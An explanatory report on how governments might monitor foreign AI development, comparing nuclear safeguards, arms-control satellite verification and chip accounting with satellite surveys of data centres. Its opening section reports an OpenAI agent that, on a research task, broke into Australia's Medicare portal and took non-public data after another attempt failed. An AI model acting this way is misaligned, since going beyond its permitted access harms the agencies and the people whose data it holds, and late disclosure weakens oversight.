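# Monitoring foreign AI development: lessons from nuclear, biological and space verification

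## What governments want to see, and the three regimes they can learn from

Monitoring foreign AI development means collecting information about the AI systems that companies or state bodies in other countries are building, with or without their consent. Governments have monitored one another's nuclear, biological and space programmes for decades. Several of their methods could in principle apply to an AI laboratory, including satellite imagery, material accounting, inspections and human sources. Almost all the companies that build the most capable AI systems are in the United States and China, so for most governments the leading laboratories are foreign and domestic law has little or no power over them.

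On 19 June 2026, an AI agent run by OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. An agent is a model that works through a task by itself, using tools such as a web browser. The agent's task was to research medical spending, and OpenAI was running it internally, without the safeguards typical of public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the sequence from emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. The agent first tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and failed. It then turned to the Medicare portal and retrieved both public and non-public data.

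OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for tip-offs from the public. Agency staff found the message the next afternoon in a daily inbox check. The Prime Minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email. The company said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient-level records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct implications minor and the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). His government now plans a regulator that could penalise AI companies for refusing independent checks of their models or for failing to report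 cybersecurity incidents "rapidly".

Up to 54 of the 83 days between the breach and the email passed before OpenAI's own security team had a record of what the agent had done. Even a foreign government with an excellent source inside the company in July might have learned nothing. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, the official inquiry by the Prime Minister's department (PM&C), found both the timing and the method of OpenAI's first disclosure inadequate. It concluded that AI developers have the best view of their models' capabilities and behaviour, but warned that even they do not know the full extent of the risks. It recommended that the government consider mandatory safety reporting with fixed deadlines.

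### Four things a government may want to know

In September, the Australian government asked about conduct, specifically what a foreign model had done and how its maker had handled it. Australia or other governments may at other times want to know something quite different, and they would need different evidence to find out.

- Where is the computing power? An answer would list the sites, their owners and the number of chips at each. Most of the evidence is physical or commercial.
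- What is the computing power doing? The same chips can train a new model, run an existing one for paying customers or do scientific work that has nothing to do with either.
- What can the resulting models do? A government may worry that a model can break into computer networks or help someone design a pathogen. Only tests on the model itself, or reports from people who have run such tests, bear on this directly.
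- Are developers keeping their safety commitments? A company may have promised to test each model before release, or to report incidents within a set time. Checking such a promise takes records and people willing to explain them.

In *Verification of Frontier AI*, a short brief by independent scientists, the UN Scientific Advisory Board judged that outsiders could check the amount, location and allocation of computing power now or in the near future, along with the origin of training data and compliance with agreed safety tests. It was much less hopeful about checking a model's inner workings, because the techniques for reading them are too weak to support reliable claims to another party, and developers struggle to verify many properties of their own models. Governments care most about what models can do, but computing power is far easier to measure, which largely explains why so many monitoring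 proposals start with chips.

Monitoring also differs from verification, although people often use the words interchangeably. Monitoring collects information. Verification uses that information to judge whether a party is keeping a specific commitment, so it requires both a commitment and a standard for how much doubt is acceptable. One dispute in the nuclear test-ban talks of early 1963 was over that standard. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, an essay on arms control and AI, recalls that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had offered three on-site inspections a year while Washington wanted seven. Seismic instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. Inspectors might settle doubtful cases, but they might also spy. Both figures were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government could accept, and neither came from a seismologist.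 The treaty that the parties signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

### How a frontier model is made

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable of its day. Building one starts with thousands of specialised chips. The UN Scientific Advisory Board estimates that one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, produces about 90 per cent of the world's most advanced AI chips. Orders, shipments and export licences therefore leave a paper trail, though an individual chip is small and easy to hide.

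The developer, or a cloud company that rents out capacity, installs the chips in a data centre and links them so they can work on one problem together. This stage is the most visible from outside because such a cluster needs a large building, a heavy electricity supply, cooling equipment and fast network connections.

The training run comes next. It starts with the model's weights, a very large set of numbers whose initial values are random. The chips give the model a piece of text or other data with part of it hidden, compare the model's guess with the hidden part, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this an enormous number of times over weeks or months. By the board's figures, the computing resources for frontier training have doubled roughly every six months for a decade, which is about a millionfold increase. A run of this size draws a great deal of power,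 so an outsider can tell from the power draw that the chips are busy, but can learn much less about what they are computing.

Training produces a file of weights. In further training, developers adjust these weights using selected examples and rewards for good answers, so that the model follows instructions, uses tools and refuses some dangerous requests. This happens on the same kind of machines and needs no new building. Capability can also grow without any change to the weights. Daley points out that a reasoning model given more computation while it works on a problem may do things it could not do before.

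Staff usually use a new model before the public does, and they may run it as an agent inside the company. The Medicare agent was being used this way. Outsiders are unlikely to notice anything at this stage unless the agent interacts with somebody else's systems, as happened in June.

A company can release a model as an online service, keeping the weights on its own servers, or publish the weights for anyone to download. Either kind of release lets a foreign government test the model itself for the first time, though only in the version the company chose to release. Publishing the weights is nearly irreversible. A 2024 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists observed that very little can then stop a model from spreading, and that users can remove its guardrails easily and cheaply. Theft of the weights has the same effect, but there is no public announcement.

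The physical traces of AI development thus come mostly from its early stages, in the chips, the building and the main training run. This helps a government that wants warning, because it can detect a run in progress before anyone has a finished model to use or copy.

### Nuclear, biological and space monitoring in outline

Nuclear monitoring developed to support safeguards, arms reduction and test bans. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons may run reactors and produce fuel, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses accounts and inspections, called safeguards, to check that they do not divert material to bombs. For arms reduction, the United States and the Soviet Union counted each other's existing missiles, first with satellites and other national technical means (a state's own remote sensors) and later also with inspectors on the ground.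 Test bans needed instruments that could detect an explosion from far away. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2024) considers the overall record a partial success. President Kennedy feared that 15, 20 or 25 nations might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Ten states have acquired them, and one, South Africa, gave them up. It is hard to say how much of this was due to monitoring, since deterrence, alliances and cost also played a part.

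Biological weapons are banned outright, but no inspectorate checks compliance. Most of the equipment and knowledge needed to make them also has peaceful uses. States that suspect a violation have had to rely largely on their own intelligence services and on people who come forward.

Space has few rules. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to place nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit, but it created no body to check satellites before or after launch. American officials at the time thought US intelligence could distinguish a weapon platform from a harmless satellite. States with good sensors still do most of the monitoring, and the rest depend on what others choose to share.

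### Two questions about any technology

Politics explains much of why the nuclear field ended up with inspectors, biology with a bare prohibition, and space with telescopes and radar. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue that the technology itself also explains some of the difference. They examined two dozen technologies that states have used to arm themselves and asked two questions about each.

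Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military activity from civilian activity. It depends on the physical features of the equipment, whether military and civilian developers follow the same path, how each side deploys the finished product, and how fast a civilian version can become a weapon. Where distinguishability is low, states need more monitoring to detect cheating.

The other question is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, which Vaynman and Volpe call integration. Monitoring can do more damage when the technology is widely used. An inspector in a nuclear fuel plant learns little about the host's tanks or aircraft, but one in a factory that supplies half the economy may learn a great deal that has nothing to do with the treaty. Vaynman and Volpe expect arms control to fare worst in what they call the "dead zone", where states need close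 access to detect violations but granting it would reveal too much.

| Technology | Can an observer tell forbidden from permitted? | How deeply embedded? | What states agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles in silos, from about 1970 | Yes; silos look unlike space launch pads | Little | Limits on numbers, at first without inspections |
| Plants that make nuclear fuel | No; the same plant can supply a bomb | Little | Peaceful use, with intrusive inspections |
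| Fermenters and other biotechnology | No; one vessel can brew beer, vaccine or a pathogen | Deeply | A ban without inspectors |
| Satellites, from about 1970 | Often not; a craft that can dock for repairs can also do damage | Deeply | No ban on anti-satellite weapons |
| Large AI clusters | In part; the size shows, the purpose does not | Deeply | No treaty |

Positions on these scales can change. In 1964 the superpowers tried to negotiate a freeze on ballistic missiles. Soviet missiles and space rockets shared boosters and launch facilities, so Washington demanded inspections of both, and Moscow refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still launched from well-known sites surrounded by equipment. The United States stopped asking for inspections, and agreements on missile numbers followed. Other scholars credit better reconnaissance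 satellites for this change. In response, Vaynman and Volpe cite a 1971 American intelligence estimate that attributed the new confidence to differences between the rockets themselves. Both probably mattered. Satellites moved in the opposite direction on these scales over the same years, as they became more versatile and armies and businesses came to depend on them. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons between 1978 and 1989 produced no agreement.

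The two scholars are pessimistic about AI. They expect military AI systems to look like civilian ones, with any clue to their purpose hidden in the code, and they expect AI to be used so widely in the economy and the armed forces that no state will open it to inspection. Their online appendix quickly codes technologies that the main study left out because they are not weapons, and it gives semiconductors and high-performance computers the same unpromising scores. They caution there that states have had little reason to want limits on such goods, so the absence of treaties does not prove that limits would be unworkable. For AI, they suggest regulating behaviour, but they concede that other states could then respond only after the damage was done, as was the case for Australia in September.

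Daley places large AI clusters between missile silos and fermenters in how easily they can be monitored. Clusters are industrial installations that consume power and depend on a concentrated supply chain, which makes them easier to monitor. But a single cluster may serve commercial products, permitted research, intelligence analysis and military programmes at once.

How hard a rule is to monitor depends heavily on what it covers. If it forbids military AI, an observer has to infer purpose from software, and Vaynman and Volpe's pessimism seems justified. If it requires states to declare any training run above a compute threshold (a set amount of computation), the observer has to estimate how much computation was used, which has physical correlates. This kind of rule improves a cluster's place on the first scale but not on the second, because a monitor might still ask for chip inventories,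 utilisation records and network traffic to confirm that a run stayed below the threshold. According to Daley, those data could also reveal how fast a state can mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are, which sites do national-security work and how a laboratory organises its most valuable process.

### Is AI enough like nuclear technology?

Vermeer compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption software and genetic engineering, and declined to pick one model for all of AI. A broad international structure like the nuclear one may suit AI that poses serious risks of widespread harm, takes substantial resources to acquire and use, and involves physical assets that can be monitored and controlled.

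Frontier training fits the last two conditions fairly well as long as it needs thousands of scarce chips in one or a few places. A finished model fits them badly because copying it costs almost nothing, although running it at scale still takes hardware. The American government tried and failed to restrict the spread of encryption software with export controls, and Vermeer advises policymakers to be wary of any scheme that depends heavily on controlling the distribution of software or model weights.

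The condition about harm depends more on agreement than on engineering. In 2024, Vermeer found that scenarios of AI catastrophe lacked the detail and rigour of those for nuclear war, and he doubted that AI would ever inspire the public fear that followed Hiroshima. Governments now have more evidence. PM&C said incidents like the Medicare breach were "warnings months ago" and are a reality today. But a minor intrusion into a statistics portal is far less shocking than the events that brought states to negotiate over nuclear technology.

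Critics of the comparison go further and say that AI is too different from nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, collects their reasons. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses across the whole economy. Software is hard to detect. Private companies lead AI development, whereas states led nuclear development in the 1940s. Experts disagree about AI's risks, and the technology changes quickly and unpredictably. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article contrasted AI with reactors, fuel, centrifuges and scientists moving across a border, which are relatively easy to notice.

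Hatz answers that scholars use the nuclear comparison in ways that do not require the two technologies to be alike. It gives them a vocabulary for strategic problems, makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss, and shows what is likely to fail. On this view, learning that a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI is also useful. This is a fair defence of studying the history, but it does not establish that any particular method would work on an AI laboratory. That requires examining what each method was able to observe.

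The objection is also somewhat weaker when applied to particular stages of the work. In one of the studies in Hatz's review, Mauricio Baker examined how nuclear arms control was verified in practice and concluded that the difficulties with AI might be reduced to a level that nuclear negotiators have handled before, provided governments focus on chips and develop the technical methods in advance. In another, Girish Sastry and colleagues also favour controlling computing hardware but note limits to the comparison with uranium. Chips give off no radiation, so hidden ones are harder to find, and publishing a trained model's weights has no nuclear equivalent.

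## Finding facilities with satellites and other remote sensors

Tens of thousands of AI chips in one building give off a great deal of heat. The equipment that removes this heat usually stands on the roof or beside the walls, where a satellite can photograph it. In 1972, satellite photographs allowed the United States and the Soviet Union to sign arms agreements that each could verify without on-site inspections.

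### Counting missiles from orbit

President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the two SALT I agreements in Moscow on 26 May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited systems for shooting down incoming missiles, and the Interim Agreement froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles on land and in submarines. Both relied on "national technical means of verification" and gave inspectors no right of entry. A declassified RAND report for the US arms control agency defined the phrase as "chiefly reconnaissance satellites of various kinds". A State Department account in Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I* describes "intensive research" into ways of checking an agreement without access to the other side's territory.

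By then the United States had been photographing Soviet territory from orbit for more than a decade. It launched Corona satellites about once a month through much of the 1960s. According to Space from Space's *Satellite Reconnaissance During the Cold War*, their pictures let analysts count every Soviet bomber, submarine and missile silo, though the analysts could not have been sure their count was complete. Corona covered wide areas but could not show technical details. From 1963 the Air Force also flew Gambit satellites, which took much sharper pictures.

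Silos suited this method because they are fixed. Building one requires a large excavation, concrete and new roads, and takes long enough for several satellites to pass over. Submarines can hide at sea, but they take years to build in a few known shipyards and later return to port. In both cases, cameras could count what the agreement limited.

Negotiators wrote many of the rules in the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972) with remote monitoring in mind. Each side could defend two areas, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos. Each area was limited to a radius of 150 kilometres and 100 launchers. Radars around the capital had to be within six circular complexes, each no more than three kilometres across. New early-warning radars had to be on the edge of the country and face outward. The treaty banned mobile land-based systems, which would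 have been much harder to count. A 1974 protocol cut the two permitted areas to one.

Under Article XII, each side agreed to use its technical means of verification in line with international law and not to interfere with the other's, which ruled out blinding or damaging a satellite that was operating lawfully. Each also agreed not to use "deliberate concealment measures" that impeded verification. Neither side, however, had to change its current construction, assembly, conversion or overhaul practices. A shipyard that had always worked under a roof could keep the roof, but a new cover over a missile site might be a violation. The two governments also set up a Standing Consultative Commission, where they could raise ambiguous activity, volunteer information and discuss unintended interference.

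Satellites were much less useful for judging what a weapon could do. Analysts noted in a Cold War study, since declassified by the National Reconnaissance Office (the agency behind the American satellites), that a limit on the number of launchers was easier to monitor than a limit on the type of warhead they carried. Similarly, a cap on ABM complexes was easier to check than a ban on upgrading ordinary air defences to shoot down missiles. The analysts warned that the features protected from concealment were a shrinking share of those that mattered for strategic stability.

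Satellites could find a missile silo without establishing its purpose. The Interim Agreement barred work on additional fixed launchers for intercontinental missiles after 1 July 1972. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification*, a critic's account, lists among alleged Soviet violations a set of new silos that Moscow described as launch control facilities. American satellites had found the silos, but the two sides still had to discuss what they were for.

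No treaty gives comparable protection to the monitoring of data centres. States can photograph one another's sites from orbit, but they have not promised to leave AI facilities visible. An AI agreement could copy Article XII almost word for word. If it kept the exception for current practices, it would forbid new disguises but would not require companies to redesign existing buildings that happen to be hard to interpret from above.

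### From a permit to an estimate of chips

Governments can now search for AI data centres using commercial satellite images, without reconnaissance satellites of their own. These images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, uses such images and public documents to survey the world's large AI data centres. As of 30 November 2026, its survey covered 99 sites with a combined IT power of 15.7 gigawatts. IT power is the electricity that servers and network equipment can draw, excluding cooling and lighting.

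The search often starts with documents, as Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains. Epoch's analysts collect candidate sites from company announcements, news reports, social media and existing databases. Local permits are especially useful in the United States, where a data centre normally needs an air-quality permit for its diesel backup generators. The application can give the generators' number and capacity, as well as the site's address, owner and even blueprints. Power connections are another lead. In 2024 MISO, an American grid operator, reported large new loads, many of them data centres.

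Images then narrow down the location. After learning that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, the analysts searched the county in Google Earth and noticed a large area of freshly cleared land. The buildings on it matched an Amazon data centre they had identified in Indiana. While looking for one of Meta's sites in Ohio, they also found Amazon and Microsoft sites.

The Federation of American Scientists considers publicly available imagery poorly suited to finding unknown data centres, but much better for tracking construction at known sites. This is a serious limitation in foreign countries where local authorities do not publish permits, because a monitor has to get the first lead some other way or search a great deal of land.

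Construction is easy to follow by satellite. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellite provides free and frequent images in which each pixel covers about ten metres, sharp enough to show crews clearing land and putting up buildings. The Federation compared these images, and sharper ones from Google Earth, with announcements by Khazna, a company building a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Khazna said in October 2024 that it had broken ground, and the images were consistent with this. In April 2025 it said the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and the metal framework was only nearing completion around August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but a monitor who relied on the press release would have thought the project was months further along than it was.

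Photographs can also expose violations of rules that cover something visible. In Memphis, Tennessee, local permits in 2024 allowed xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, to install 15 temporary gas turbines at its Colossus data centre. Photographs taken from an aircraft in spring 2025 showed 35, which the Federation calls a clear violation. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines. A satellite image from October 2025 showed 12 turbines, and by then xAI had approval for 15 permanent ones.

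To tell a finished data centre from a warehouse or factory, Epoch AI looks for a combination of features:

- Cooling equipment, usually rectangular units with fans on top, on the roof or around the building.
- Backup generators, which look like a row of plain containers along one side.
- A substation, where power arrives from the grid. American substations usually stand in the open, while Chinese ones are often inside a building with cables coming out of it.

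The Federation adds that a large building with only lorries and loading bays around its edges is probably a warehouse. It says that identifying most of these features requires a resolution of 50 centimetres per pixel. Counting the fans on a cooling unit requires about 30 centimetres or better.

The fans matter because almost all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat. Jean-Stanislas Denain, a researcher at Epoch AI, told reporters for 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that cooling is "a very useful clue" when a site's power consumption is unknown. From the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, Epoch AI worked out how much heat a unit can remove given its type, its floor area, and the number and width of its fans. It then calculates:

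IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. The next calculation turns power into chips:

Number of chips = IT power ÷ (rated power of one chip × equipment overhead)

This second overhead covers the processors, memory and networking around each chip. For servers not built around Nvidia chips, Epoch AI uses a combined factor of 1.74. It usually infers the type of chip from what the owner was buying about three months before the building opened. It then converts the total into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing power.

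Each step adds uncertainty. Product specifications suggest that true cooling capacity could be twice or half the model's figure, but the estimates have been closer in practice. In two cases Epoch AI obtained the true capacity, and its estimates were nearly perfect. In others, the model's estimates were between 77 and 118 per cent of a reference value. This somewhat overstates the model's accuracy, because Epoch AI had adjusted the model using the same reference data. Epoch AI expects 80 per cent of its power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the real figure.

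Mistaking one kind of cooler for another causes much larger errors. When the analysts mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, the model gave 1.5 gigawatts, an unrealistic figure for a building of that size. The cooling model does not cover Amazon's standard buildings because they have no obvious fans outside, even though they can hold tens of thousands of chips. The analysts recognised the Mississippi buildings by their shape.

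For these reasons, Epoch AI prefers to use several independent sources. At OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, it compared six estimates of total power per building, which ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and settled on 147.

### A site in Nebraska and a site in Inner Mongolia

Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, shows that the method can be precise but depends on assumptions. One image of a building there shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres wide. The model calculates a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts from these details. A permit lists the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts.

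Owners often install more cooling than they need, however, so this figure is closer to an upper limit than a measurement of the chips inside. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, the site's entry in the survey, lists only 79 megawatts of IT power for each of three buildings, 237 in total, and estimates that the site holds the equivalent of 199,000 H100s.

According to that entry, clearing began in November 2021 and the first building was running by April 2024, so a government watching Omaha through imagery would have had more than two years' notice of it. The second building followed in November 2024. Epoch AI dates the third to the end of June 2026 because an image from mid-May showed little construction work remaining.

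Although the three buildings have the same IT power, Epoch AI estimates that the first holds 40,000 H100-equivalents, the second 48,000 and the third 111,000, because it assumes that Google filled the newer buildings with newer and more efficient chips. The assumption is reasonable, but it is based on estimates of chip ownership and cannot be confirmed from overhead imagery. In late 2024 the computing researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that imagery was of limited use for tracking computing power because the number and type of chips are so hard to determine from it. The Omaha figures support both their position and that of the Federation of American Scientists, which accepts that cameras cannot see indoor hardware but defends imagery for checking visible construction and making broad estimates of capacity.

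A site in a country that restricts information is a more interesting test for a foreign government. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) examines a campus in Inner Mongolia owned by Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips. Its three zones contain nearly identical three-storey buildings, but those in the north zone have far fewer cooling towers. They therefore probably do not house powerful AI chips, which need much more power and cooling in the same space than ordinary servers. The paper identifies four AI buildings in the other two zones that appear complete and have a combined capacity of 286 megawatts.

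They also looked for signs that the buildings were running. One image appeared to show water vapour above a cooling tower. In another, coloured "ghosts" around the fans indicate that the blades were moving when the satellite took the picture. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* also treats the cars parked outside one building as evidence. From these signs, three of the four buildings appeared to be running by August 2026, and a local government notice suggested that the fourth was complete but not yet operating.

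The same entry puts the current IT power of the three running buildings at 170 megawatts. This is lower than 286 because it excludes the fourth building and adjusts for empty racks, based on a reported occupancy rate of about 76 per cent for the surrounding district. Using Huawei's estimated chip sales, Cottier and Bye conclude that the site was running the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. That is too imprecise for enforcing a limit of, say, 100,000, but it does show that Horinger is far smaller than Colossus 2, the Tennessee site with the most computing power in the world, which they estimate has about 14 times as much.

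Epoch AI estimated on 3 December 2026 that its survey covered 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, up from 15 per cent in November 2025. The confidence interval is wide, from 30 to 79 per cent, because the world total is estimated from chip sales. Most of the surveyed sites are in the United States. Many of the missing sites may be data centres below 100 megawatts, which Epoch AI says could add up to a significant amount.

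China is harder to survey from public sources, partly because several of the largest data-centre landlords have never listed on a stock exchange and so do not publish the filings that analysts use elsewhere. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) report in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* that published estimates of the country's data-centre capacity differ by a factor of 15. Their own survey, for the industry research firm SemiAnalysis, maps more than 1,000 facilities of all kinds and puts the total at over 24 gigawatts.

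### Why detection fades below 10 megawatts

Epoch AI concentrates on large sites, many of them announced by their owners. A government worried about an undeclared facility needs to know how small a site satellites can find. In *How to Catch a GPU*, a July study for the Existential Risk Observatory, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) consider detection mostly reliable above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, and much less so below that.

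The main reason is that larger sites use different cooling equipment. A 10-megawatt site needs cooling towers or large water-cooled plants, which only make economic sense above 5 to 10 megawatts. Such a site can fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, and few buildings that small have this equipment. In the United States, only 3 per cent of commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 per cent of larger ones. An array of towers beside a small building therefore stands out, whereas smaller sites use the same types of cooler as neighbouring buildings.

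| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling | What else looks similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plants | Few buildings of the same size |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers on a roof or pad | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, offices |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary outdoor condensers; the whole site fits in a 12-metre container | A large share of commercial buildings |

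Searching for smaller data centres also means checking more candidates. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, which is probably too low because it misses many private and Chinese sites. Between 10,000 and 30,000 exceed 0.1 megawatts. At that level, a monitor also has to rule out ordinary businesses with similar power demand, of which the United States alone has millions. A method that wrongly flagged only one building in a thousand would still produce a thousand false alarms in a search of a million buildings, and someone would have to investigate each one.

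The evidence for the 10-megawatt figure is thin. Koopmanschap and Barten say it rests on a single open-source analysis, which used a program by the researcher Joshua Clymer to classify buildings in satellite images as data centres or something else. The program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed all four below that size, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. These misses fit the explanation about cooling equipment. The analysis shows that detection is possible at 10 megawatts, but it does not establish the smallest detectable facility. More effort might find smaller sites, and intelligence agencies may have better methods than those in published research.

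The megawatt figure is also more dependable than the chip figure, because satellites detect cooling and don't measure computing power directly. Epoch AI estimates that 10 megawatts supports about 4,800 H100-equivalents at Horinger but about 14,000 in Google's newest Omaha building. A country with less efficient chips needs a larger, more visible site to get the same computing power. As its chips improve, it can fit more computing power below the limit, and the amount that a dangerous model requires may also fall.

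Other sensors help mainly by checking what satellites have already found. A data centre draws power steadily day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use much less at night. But smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock, and the United States alone has at least 137 cryptocurrency mines. The local utility holds the electricity records, and a foreign government cannot normally ask it for help. Where a monitor can get the records, they may reveal unusual power use at a site that looks like an ordinary warehouse.

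Drones and aircraft can take sharper pictures than satellites, and from better angles, but a state can close its airspace to them. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones to judge whether a site is running. Instruments that pick up vibration, sound or electromagnetic emissions must be near the building, so Koopmanschap and Barten regard them as a way to confirm a suspicion rather than to search. Intercepted communications reveal little about training, because the heavy traffic between chips stays on the site's internal network.

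All these estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Concealment raises the size at which detection becomes reliable. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think one at the top of that range would be hard to conceal. They base their rough upper bound on counts of chips that nobody has traced to an owner, not on imagery.

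### What the chips are doing

A government can find a large data centre, estimate how many chips it holds and see its fans turning without knowing whether the chips are training a model or serving customers, since both produce heat. Epoch AI defines an AI data centre as one that may experiment on, train or deploy models, and does not try to separate these uses.

Moving fans and water vapour show little more than that a building was working when the satellite passed over. Epoch AI says average power consumption at the sites it covers is typically 60 to 80 per cent of capacity because of idle time and maintenance, but a photograph of the cooling equipment cannot show which chips were idle. The dated observations in the Horinger entry also jump from June 2025 to March 2026, and a training run lasting weeks or months could start and finish in such a gap. A government with its own satellites can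 look more often, but it will still see only the outside of the building.

Images also show little about how the chips are linked, because the cables may run underground or indoors. Epoch AI treats buildings up to about 10 kilometres apart as one data centre and notes that they may or may not share a network. Two campuses with the same number of chips could differ greatly in the largest model they could train, depending on their networks.

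Satellite images also don't show who is using a data center. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent capacity from cloud providers, often on secret terms. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes a 221-megawatt site in Inner Mongolia where ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, "possibly" owns and uses the chips. The evidence that the site handles training-related work comes from a public statement by its operator, VNET.

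DeepSeek, one of China's best-known AI developers, is building a data centre in the same region and plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips there. TechNode (2026), citing people familiar with the matter, reports that DeepSeek intends to use the chips to serve customers and currently has no plans to train models on them. If DeepSeek started training models there after the site opened, the buildings and cooling equipment could look the same in satellite images.

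## Accounting for nuclear material and for AI chips

Accounting starts from the supply of a controlled item, whereas a government that counts chips using overhead imagery has to infer the number from cooling equipment and guesses about what the owner bought. Inspectors establish how much of the item exists, follow it whenever it changes hands, and count it again at intervals. The IAEA has used this method on uranium and plutonium for decades. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found that most include a registry of chip locations.

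### The balance equation

The IAEA divides a country's nuclear industry into "material balance areas". An area may be a whole plant or part of one, as long as the operator can measure everything that enters or leaves it. The operator keeps a running account of the material inside and, typically once a year, stops to measure what is actually there. In its safeguards glossary, the IAEA compares the two figures with a simple sum:

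material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant begins the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 2,000 kg and ships 1,900 kg. It should end the year with 600 kg. If the operator measures only 594 kg, 6 kg is unaccounted for. The full calculation also adds any plutonium a reactor has created and subtracts losses such as radioactive decay and measured waste.

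Inspectors check these figures independently. They compare the plant's records with the state's reports, match each sender's shipments with the receiver's deliveries, weigh containers and take samples for laboratory analysis. They also have to allow for deliberate deception. The glossary's examples include overstating waste, replacing real fuel with dummies, and borrowing material from another plant during an inspection.

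The form of the material determines whether a difference between the records and the material on hand is suspicious. Most reactors hold fuel assemblies that inspectors can identify and count, so the difference should be zero. Any other result indicates a problem, even if it is only a bookkeeping mistake. At plants that process powders, liquids or gases, some difference is normal because no measurement is exact and material sticks inside the equipment.

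### How much, and how soon

The IAEA also needed to define a loss large enough to matter. Its "significant quantity" is the approximate amount of material that might be enough to make one nuclear explosive, allowing for manufacturing losses. The agency then set goals for how quickly inspectors should detect such a loss, based roughly on how long a state would need to turn the material into metal bomb components.

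| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make components | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium, or highly enriched uranium, not in used fuel | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days for metal; 1–3 weeks for most other forms | One month |
| The same materials in used reactor fuel | The same amounts | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

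The detection goals come from the IAEA's 2001 glossary, which allows longer intervals in states where the agency has concluded there is no undeclared nuclear material or activity. For plutonium metal, the one-month goal is longer than a state would need to make weapon components, so inspectors could meet the goal and still discover the loss after the state had made them.

### Measurement error at a large plutonium plant

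A reprocessing plant dissolves used reactor fuel and separates out the plutonium. The IAEA expects an uncertainty of 1 per cent when such a plant closes its material balance. For a plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and takes stock annually, the standard error is therefore 80 kg.

Inspectors do not want to accuse an honest operator too often. If they accept a false alarm in 5 per cent of cases, they have to set the alarm at 1.645 standard errors, or about 132 kg. A real loss of 132 kg would trigger it only half the time, because measurement error is as likely to hide part of the loss as to exaggerate it. For a 95 per cent chance of detection, the loss has to be another 1.645 standard errors larger, which brings it to about 3.3 standard errors, or 264 kg (33 significant quantities). A theft of 8 kg would raise the chance of an alarm only from 5 per cent to about 6.

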